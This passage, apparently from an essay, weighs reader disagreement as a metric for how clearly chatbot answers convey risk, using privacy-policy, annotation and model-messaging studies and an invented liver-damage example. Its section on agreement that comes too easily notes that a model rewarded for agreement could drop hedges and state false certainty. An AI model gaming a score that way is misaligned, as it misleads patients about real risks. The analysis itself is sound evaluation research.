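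This precedent supports using reader disagreement as a warning that an answer may need rewording, rather than as a grade for reliability. People rewrite a requirement when they get a warning about it, but nobody concludes from a clearly worded document that the system it describes will work.

### Privacy policies

Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues apply this argument to law in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*. They asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers nine questions about what several websites' privacy policies said. The groups agreed on the meaning of some statements about collecting and deleting data, but differed on others, especially those about sharing data. People within the same group also disagreed, including the experts. Reidenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguous wording keeps the policies from informing the public, and that the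 policies could legally count as unfair and deceptive.

That study covered only six policies. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) covered 26, with nine questions about each, for a total of 234. Five graduate students with a background in law and policy answered every question, and ten crowd workers answered the nine questions for each policy. The researchers counted a group as agreeing if at least 80 percent of its members gave the same answer.

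In the published counts, the students failed to agree on 54 of the 234 questions and the crowd workers on 103. Wilson and colleagues later found that an error had left out some agreements, so both numbers are probably too high. Even so, trained readers with no time limit sometimes disagreed about what a company had told its customers.

Readers could also agree by choosing a question's "unclear" option. For 25 of the 26 policies, the students agreed that the text was unclear about or did not address whether the company shared health information. The crowd workers agreed on this for 24. A simple agreement score would be close to perfect here, even though the readers had learned nothing about what happens to their health data.

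The rule for software requirements treats such answers differently. Nine of the 17 professionals called "electrical characteristics and interface" ambiguous, and their votes counted against the phrase because they supported neither reading. Anyone who scores chatbot answers has to choose between these approaches. An answer that leaves every reader saying "unknown" about a drug's effect on the liver is a good one if nobody has studied that effect, but a bad one if trials found a clear rate and the answer left it out.

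### When readers share a mistake

The most obvious objection is that readers can share a mistake, as patients do with official drug-label terms such as "rare", or can all correctly understand a false answer. Faithfulness Divergence is at least sensitive to this problem. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, wrong answers that sounded confident and on which the simulated readers agreed had the worst average score.

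One reply is that agreement is often good evidence of a correct reading. Wilson and colleagues found that when crowd workers agreed about a privacy policy, their answer matched the students' 92 to 98 percent of the time, depending on how much agreement was required. The comparison left out questions on which the students disagreed, so it covers the easier cases. Still, crowd workers very rarely agreed on an interpretation that the students rejected.

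The drug labels probably differ because careful reading can show what a policy says about location data, but not that regulators define "rare" as at most 1 patient in 1,000. Agreement among readers is therefore weaker evidence when a text uses ordinary words in a technical sense, as chatbots may do when they repeat material from leaflets or climate reports.

A better reply is to check readings against a *reference reading*, which is what the text was meant to convey. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) do this for messages between language models. They treat misinterpretation as a reliability problem and define the risk as the probability that the receiver reconstructs a task other than the one intended. For example, one model might take "urgent" in "prioritise urgent cases" to mean that symptoms are severe, and another might take it to mean that patients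 need treatment soon.

To measure the risk, they show a receiving model the message and ask which task it describes. The options are a fresh description of the intended task, several similar but different tasks, and "none of these/unclear". They repeat this six times with new wording and a new order of options. They also have the model carry out the task in separate runs, so they can tell whether it misunderstood the message or understood it but couldn't do the work.

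A similar test would work with people. A researcher could show them the liver answer and ask how many patients in 100 it says will suffer liver damage, with the choices "about 1", "about 5", "about 20", "about 50" and "it doesn't say". If all six readers chose 50 when the answer was based on a rate of 20, the test would record six failures, while an agreement score would record a success.

A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a reference reading, whereas in the experiments with models, the researchers chose the intended task beforehand. For the liver answer, the reference could be the rate in the trial the chatbot cites, or an estimate based on how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. The two may differ, and using the trial rate tests the chatbot's use of evidence as well as its wording.

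Asking experts for the right reading has its own risk, because they can read what they already know into the text. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and crowd workers what relationship sentences expressed between two medical terms. One sentence credited a physician with first identifying the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as saying that haemophilia causes the disease, because they knew that it does, while the crowd workers read it more literally and didn't. A doctor asked what "unlikely" means in the liver answer might similarly report the drug's real risk instead of the risk the answer conveys.

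### Agreement that comes too easily

If developers treated reader agreement as a goal, a model could improve its score by dropping its hedges or by using only those that people interpret similarly. In Kucharski's quiz, people agreed much more closely on what "about even" means than on what "unlikely" means, so a model that described every risk as "about even" would score higher than one that chose its words carefully.

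Evaluators can avoid rewarding clear but inaccurate wording by comparing reader agreement only between wordings that convey the same evidence. If the evidence supports a risk of about 20 percent, "unlikely" can be compared with "about one patient in five", but "about even" is excluded because readers, on average, take it to mean a much higher risk. This method works only when the evaluator knows what the evidence supports.

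Researchers can also produce agreement by accident through the instructions they give. Aroyo and Welty report that more precise instructions for annotators eliminate disagreement without making the annotations better. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital in a sentence about her leaving it. Everyone who followed the rule would agree, but the data would not include the plainest reading of the sentence.

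In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect by giving four language models 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. The models first described each comment's main argument in their own words, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions. The models then repeated the task using 17 categories written by experts.

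| How the four models' answers compared | Own words | Expert list |
|---|---|---|
| All four gave the same argument | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on whether the comment supported the rule | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The list greatly reduced the widest splits, but it didn't necessarily make the models' interpretations of the comments more accurate. Their choices from the list matched human labels only 41 to 70 percent of the time. Najera and colleagues conclude that the list suppressed disagreement without resolving it.

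Some of the original disagreement may have been about phrasing, since the models had only a word or two to name an argument. The readers were also models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would disagree. But a study of people would also find more agreement about "unlikely" if it asked them to choose between "low risk" and "high risk" than if it asked for a percentage, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

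### Disagreement without a fault in the text

In one public comment, a convenience store worker objected that the rule would force shops to display food that would spoil. The four models described the argument as "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, in two cases, "small business impact". All three descriptions are reasonable. If four people's summaries of a chatbot's answer differed in this way, it would be odd to conclude that the answer was unclear.

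*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) calls differences between people's labels "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. People may label a text differently because it is ambiguous, because they are unsure, because they really disagree, or because several answers are correct. Plank separates these causes from errors such as lapses of attention. Machine learning research has usually replaced people's different labels with a single one, often by majority vote. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) review research published from 2020 to 2025 and call this practice of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

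This work is a good reason not to treat every difference between readers as a defect, but it also supports using disagreement to learn about a text. Aroyo and Welty compare a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus with one that says people used DDT on typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. Readers all agreed that the first sentence says antibiotics treat typhus, but they were divided over the second, which only hints at it. Aroyo and Welty would give the first sentence more weight when training or testing software, so in effect they score sentences by reader disagreement.

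They also consider other explanations before attributing disagreement to the sentence. A worker who disagrees with nearly everyone on nearly everything is probably careless. If people can't choose between two categories whatever the sentence, the problem is the categories. In their medical data, neither experts nor other readers could tell whether a sentence expressed "cause" or "side effect", although the two had different definitions.

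The same checks would help with chatbot answers, and asking a narrow question avoids some of the problem. "What chance of liver damage does this answer describe?" has far fewer good answers than "What is the main point?" People's values and circumstances affect their responses mostly when researchers ask what they would do. If researchers ask for the number instead and apply the same cut-off to everyone, patients' different attitudes to risk don't affect the score.

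Disagreement caused by readers' different beliefs about the base rate is harder to remove, though the writer is partly responsible for it if the answer could have stated the rate. Plank regards separating errors from real variation as an unsolved problem, so a disagreement score will include some differences that no rewording could fix.

### Vagueness and thin evidence

Suppose the trials of the drug were so small that the risk could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. A chatbot that says so is being accurate. If six people each have to give a single number, they might write 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40, as they did for "unlikely". The answer would get the same poor score as that vague word, even though all six people understood it.

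The question causes this disagreement. If the researcher asks for a range, all six readers can write "5 to 40" and agree. The readers of "unlikely" would probably give six different ranges, because the word doesn't specify one. Asking for ranges therefore separates uncertainty about the liver, which the answer should convey, from unhelpful uncertainty about what the words mean.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a range. "Nobody has tested how this drug affects the liver" is a clear sentence that implies no number. Readers who are required to give a number will rely on what they know about other drugs, and their answers will vary widely. Including an option such as "the answer doesn't say" prevents the researcher from treating that variation as a flaw in the sentence.

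The objection is strongest when an answer uses a loose word on purpose because any range would be made up. A chatbot with a few case reports to go on might write "there have been some reports of liver damage". Readers will infer different risks, and the chatbot has no basis for adding a number that would reduce the disagreement. But it could still say that there are too few reports to estimate a rate, so that readers know not to infer one.

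### A text and its readers

A disagreement score describes a text and a group of readers, as Chantree and colleagues recognised, so a low score that a developer might like to advertise for its chatbot could change with different texts or readers. In the privacy study, the experts interpreted some policies differently from the students and crowd workers. When language models were the readers, their rates of misunderstanding the same messages differed by a factor of 4 to 13, and their ranking changed from one dataset to another.

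Reader disagreement depends on who the readers are, which is a reason to name them but not to give up on the score. The rate of liver damage from a drug also depends on who takes it, and doctors still find the rate useful if they know what kind of patients the trial enrolled. "Adults in Britain without medical training" would be a usable description of a group of readers, but "users" would be too broad because it could include both pharmacists and people who struggle with percentages.

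A developer can also estimate reader disagreement for a whole model by averaging over many answers, with as few as two readings of each. Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 answers and has two different people read each one, for 2,000 readings in total. The average gap between the two readings is an unbiased estimate of the mean difference. If readings of the same answer typically have a standard deviation of 13 points, the standard error of that average is about 0.4 points, or somewhat more if some answers are much vaguer than others.

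Two readers are far too few to judge any one of the 1,000 answers. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of disagreement about medical sentences stabilized with 15 to 20 readers per sentence. But their published comparison pools 30 sentences, so it is better evidence about the set than about each sentence.

The average also depends on the questions. A chatbot that people mostly use for arithmetic will appear clearer than one they use for medical advice. To compare two chatbots fairly, a researcher would have to give both the same questions and draw the readers from the same group.

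### Three wordings of one answer

The objections are easier to weigh with an example. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients on the drug suffer liver damage, and the evidence available to the chatbot supports a range of 10 to 30 percent. The chatbot could write one of three sentences:

- **Flat assertion:** "This drug doesn't damage the liver."
- **Hedge:** "Liver damage is possible but unlikely."
- **Hedge with a range:** "Liver damage is possible but unlikely (10–30% of patients)."

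The readings in the table are invented. Each sentence has six readers, and a reader's calibration error is the distance between their number and the true rate of 20 percent.

| | Flat assertion | Hedge | Hedge with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings (percent) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30 |
| Average reading | 1.7 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean difference between two readers | 2.7 points | 16 points | 8.7 points |
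| Average calibration error | 18.3 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Threshold disagreement at 12 percent | 0 | 8/15 | 5/15 |
| Readers on the wrong side of 12 percent | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Threshold disagreement at 22 percent | 0 | 8/15 | 8/15 |
| Readers on the wrong side of 22 percent | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Readers agree far more on how to read the flat assertion than on the other two sentences, even though it is false. A model rewarded only for agreement would learn to write flat assertions. Ranking the three sentences by calibration error is more sensible, since it places the range best and the flat assertion worst.

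Measuring threshold disagreement doesn't solve the problem. The flat assertion scores a perfect zero at both thresholds because all six readers make the same choice, whether or not it is right. They all choose wrongly if patients should refuse the drug at a risk above 12 percent, but if the cut-off is 22 percent, they are all right to take it, though only by luck. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the true rate.

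The range helps less with decisions than the mean difference suggests. It puts one more reader on the correct side of the 12 percent cut-off but doesn't change the split at 22 percent. Because 22 percent lies inside the range, careful readers can still end up on either side of it, and no honest wording based on this evidence could settle the decision for someone using that cut-off.

Agreement is most useful for comparing the two hedged sentences. Their average readings are identical, so a calibration score that gives each sentence a single number can't distinguish them. The mean difference between readers shows that the version with the range is clearer.

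Even average calibration error can be lowest for the flat assertion when the risk is low. If the true rate were 10 percent, the errors would be 8.3 points for the flat assertion, 11.7 for the hedge and 10 for the range, because denying a small risk puts readers only a few points off. The logarithmic penalty that Band and colleagues use avoids this problem, because it becomes infinite for the four readers who wrote 0 once one patient is harmed.

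### Four ways to use the measure

An evaluator could make reader disagreement a main score, report it alongside calibration, use it only to find bad wording, or leave it out. Each of the first three uses requires different information.

| Use | Named group of readers | Reference reading or true rate | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Needed, with a fair sample of their questions | Needed, or false certainty wins | Needed if the score should reflect decisions |
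| Beside calibration | Needed | Needed for the calibration figure | Needed only for answers that inform a known decision |
| Finding bad wording | Needed, at least roughly | Not needed to flag a sentence, but needed to check the new version | Helpful for deciding what to flag |

If a *headline score* penalizes reader disagreement without using a reference reading or a true rate, a model can score well by sounding certain. When the evaluator has either one, they can measure each reader's error directly. Those errors already include the effects of disagreement, so a separate penalty for it would count the same misreadings twice. The third premise of the argument is right that a measure of dependability should register misreadings, but it doesn't follow that disagreement should be the measure.

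*Reporting disagreement beside calibration* avoids the double counting if the evaluator splits the average squared error into disagreement and shared error, as with the drug-label terms. The flat assertion has an average squared error of 342, of which 336 is shared error, so it needs a different claim. The hedge has an error of 142, all of it disagreement, and needs a number beside the word.

Najera and colleagues also recommend publishing disagreement alongside accuracy. Their models judged whether a comment supported the rule with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, but they organised the arguments very differently, which the accuracy figures did not reflect. Reporting both measures is the most informative of the four uses for a published comparison of chatbots. It is also expensive, because it requires questions with known answers and a sample of human readers.

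*Finding bad wording* takes fewer resources and has precedents. Yang and de Roeck's software is meant to warn people about risky requirements, and Wilson and colleagues suggest asking website operators to clarify passages that crowd workers disagree about. A chatbot developer could similarly find and clarify the ambiguous phrases its model uses most.

The experiments on messages between models suggest that such repairs can work without a separate version for each reader. Rewriting the messages to reduce the risk of misinterpretation cut failures by 44 percent, mostly through a repair that helped every receiver. Asking a question about the receiver first lowered the failure rate only from 3.84 to 3.79 percent. The same paper proves that information about the receiver helps only if it changes which message is best. People may differ in ways that models don't, so the result needs testing with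 human readers. But if "about 20 patients in 100" is the clearest wording for both pharmacists and patients, a developer can use it without knowing which of them is asking.

A developer who rewrites a sentence to reduce reader disagreement should still check the new version against the evidence. Otherwise "liver damage is unlikely" could become "liver damage won't happen", which readers would interpret more consistently only because it wrongly rules out the risk.

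Leaving disagreement out is reasonable when an evaluator already scores each reader's forecasts against what happened, as Band and colleagues do, because scattered readings lower that score anyway. It is also better than publishing a disagreement figure based on five readers of one answer. It is harder to defend when the evaluation assigns a single probability to each hedge, because that score doesn't measure how far apart readers are.
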